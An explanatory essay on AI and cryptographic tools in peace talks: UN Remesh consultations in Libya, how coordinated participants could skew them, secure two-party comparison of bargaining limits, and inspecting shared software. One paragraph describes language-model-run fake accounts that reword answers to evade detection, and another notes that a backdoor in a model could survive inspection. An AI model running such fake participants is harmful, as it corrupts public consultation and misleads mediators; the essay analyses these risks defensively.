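The UN has used AI to consult the public during peace talks, which gives outsiders a way to influence the mediator. It works with Remesh, an American start-up. Participants write answers to open questions, rate each other's answers, and then see what fraction of the group agrees with them. A session usually has about ten questions and takes 15 to 60 minutes, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). By then the UN had run more than 60 sessions, in places including Libya, Yemen, Iraq and Haiti.

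Stephanie Williams, the head of the UN mission in Libya, held a session with 1,000 Libyans in January 2021. More than 70% agreed that a recent meeting of the political forum's advisory committee had gone well, according to UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021). Zaptia cautions in *Libyans fear obstructive status quo, want elections, end of transition* (2021) that the published results are the mission's own summary.

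It is hard to tell how much these sessions affected the talks. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) points out that the parties reached a ceasefire a week after the first one. But that session, in October 2020, appears to have been the one UNSMIL describes as held with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 to prepare for a separate youth track. A joint military commission agreed the ceasefire, and it might well have done so without the session.

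A hostile party could try to fill a session with coordinated participants. Let *s* be the share of genuine participants who agree with a statement, and *f* the share of the whole session that the attacker controls. If his people all disagree, the reported agreement is

*s*(1 − *f*).

To push 70% support below half, he needs *f* to be just over 2/7, or 286 people in a session of 1,000. If they all agree instead, the reported figure is *s*(1 − *f*) + *f*, and turning 40% support into a majority takes 167 people. Some of these participants could be one person using several phones, or accounts run by a language model. A model can also word each answer differently, so staff can't rely on copied text to spot them.

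None of these accounts reports that anyone flooded a Remesh session in Libya, but some people had a motive to do so. RNW Media's *The War Beyond Weapons* describes Stanford research which found that online networks linked to Russia's Wagner Group aggressively tried to disrupt the Libyan Political Dialogue Forum in November 2020.

How participants are recruited largely determines how easy flooding is. The Libya Herald's *UNSMIL launches Libyan Political Dialogue Forum interactive platform* (2020) reports that a separate UN website for the same forum invited Libyans to take part by registering. Open registration reaches more people but makes it easier to create fake participants. Single-use invitations from trusted local organisations would be safer, although an attacker could infiltrate one of those organisations.

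Identity checks would stop many false accounts but could endanger the real participants. *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (Hemrajani and Tan, 2025) reports that the Libyan sessions were anonymous. There were good reasons for that. In ICIP's *Peace in the digital age*, Williams recalls that online hate speech and disinformation directly endangered women who were negotiating or building peace. As a compromise, a local organisation could check participants' identities and give them codes that the UN can't link to their names.

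The software's confidence scores won't reveal flooding by fake participants. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023), written by staff of Remesh and the UN, describes a machine-learning method that produces results within minutes and calculates how certain each one is. But that score measures certainty about what the participants think, and it can be high even when a quarter of them are fake. A mediator would learn more by comparing the result with a telephone survey of randomly chosen people, or by checking whether people recruited through one channel gave very different answers from the rest.

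### Asking only whether a deal is possible

Two states can use secure two-party computation to learn whether their limits overlap without revealing those limits to each other or to a mediator. Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982 using the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

In the port example, A's limit is 100 and B's is 60. One standard method works like this:

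1. Both sides agree on a small circuit of logic gates that compares two numbers. In binary, 100 is 1100100 and 60 is 0111100. The circuit finds the first place where the digits differ and answers yes if A has the 1 there.
2. A's computer assigns two random keys to every wire in the circuit, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It encrypts each gate so that the keys going in unlock only the correct key coming out.
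3. A sends B the encrypted circuit and the keys for A's own digits. B can't tell which digits they stand for.
4. B gets the keys for its digits through a procedure called oblivious transfer. It gives B one key from each pair, without A learning which one.
5. B's computer unlocks the gates in turn until it reaches the last key, which means yes or no, and sends that key to A.

Both sides learn that a deal is possible, and neither computer ever holds both numbers. No language model takes part in the calculation.

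This basic version assumes that both sides follow the steps. A could cheat by encrypting a different circuit, such as one that reveals B's first digit. Stronger versions make A prove that it encrypted the right circuit. Even then, B could refuse to pass on the answer, and spyware on A's laptop could read the 100 as an official types it.

The answer also reveals information about A's limit. After an honest yes, B knows that A would pay at least 60. B can learn more by entering a false number. If B enters 95 and the answer is yes, it knows it can hold out for 95. If B knows that A's limit is a whole number from 40 to 120, and A enters 100 every time, B can find the exact figure in at most seven runs by repeatedly halving the range. The two sides should therefore agree to run the test only once.

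### Why the parties would still misstate their limits

Cryptography can keep a reported number secret, but it can't ensure that the number is true. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this is a problem for any bargaining procedure, not just badly designed ones.

Let *v* be the most A would pay and *c* the least B would accept. Each side knows its own number and has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two numbers are independent, the distributions are continuous, and their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is possible. The theorem shows that no procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

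- Each side follows the strategy that is best for it, given what the other side does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.
- The sides make a deal whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

In the port example, the procedure could make honesty safe by charging A the minimum that B reports and paying B the limit that A reports. Neither side's own report would then affect its price, so neither could gain by lying. The difficulty is that A would pay 60 and B would receive 100, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 40, which is the whole joint gain.

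Without that money, both sides misstate their limits in their own favor. Suppose each thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 120, and the computer sets the price halfway between their reports if these overlap. In one well-known equilibrium, A reports a maximum of about 87 instead of 100, and B reports a minimum of about 73 instead of 60. They still make a deal, at 80. But if B's minimum were 90, B would report about 93, and the computer would show no possible deal even though a deal would give them a joint gain of 10.

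In this equilibrium, the parties reach a deal only if their limits are at least 20 apart. About 44% of possible deals fail, but these are the least valuable, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total gain. With these probabilities, no procedure without outside money does better on average.

Despite the theorem, the secure test could still keep two tired delegations at the table when each thinks the other's limit is out of reach. But the parties should agree beforehand that a "no" doesn't prove talks are hopeless. A real treaty also covers many issues, so they would have to score whole packages of terms before comparing anything, which gives them more to misstate.

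### Inspecting the machine together

If both sides depend on the same software, each will want to know that the other hasn't altered it. They could inspect it together, as states have tried to do in arms control. In a joint project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway designed a device to check an object said to come from a nuclear warhead. It showed inspectors only a red or green light, to keep the measurements secret. With several identical devices, one side can choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

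The same approach works well for the comparison program, which is short enough for experts from both sides to read line by line, but poorly for a language model, because both delegations could examine every weight and still miss a backdoor.

After an inspection, the parties still need to know that the machine is running the approved software. Hardware attestation can help them check this. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret signing key. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software. It signs the fingerprint together with a random number that a delegation has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old answer. Each delegation checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one from the inspection.

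A matching fingerprint, like a signature on a model's files, doesn't rule out bias that was in the model from the start. The parties also have to trust the company that made the chip, which may be difficult if that company is subject to one party's laws. Researchers have extracted secret keys from several kinds of these chips after getting physical access to the machine, so B shouldn't rely on attestation alone if the machine is in A's foreign ministry.

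The secure comparison largely avoids this last problem, because each side can run its half on its own computer. Doing the same with a large language model is still very slow. For a shared adviser, the parties would probably need a host they both trust, with guards from both delegations outside the server room.
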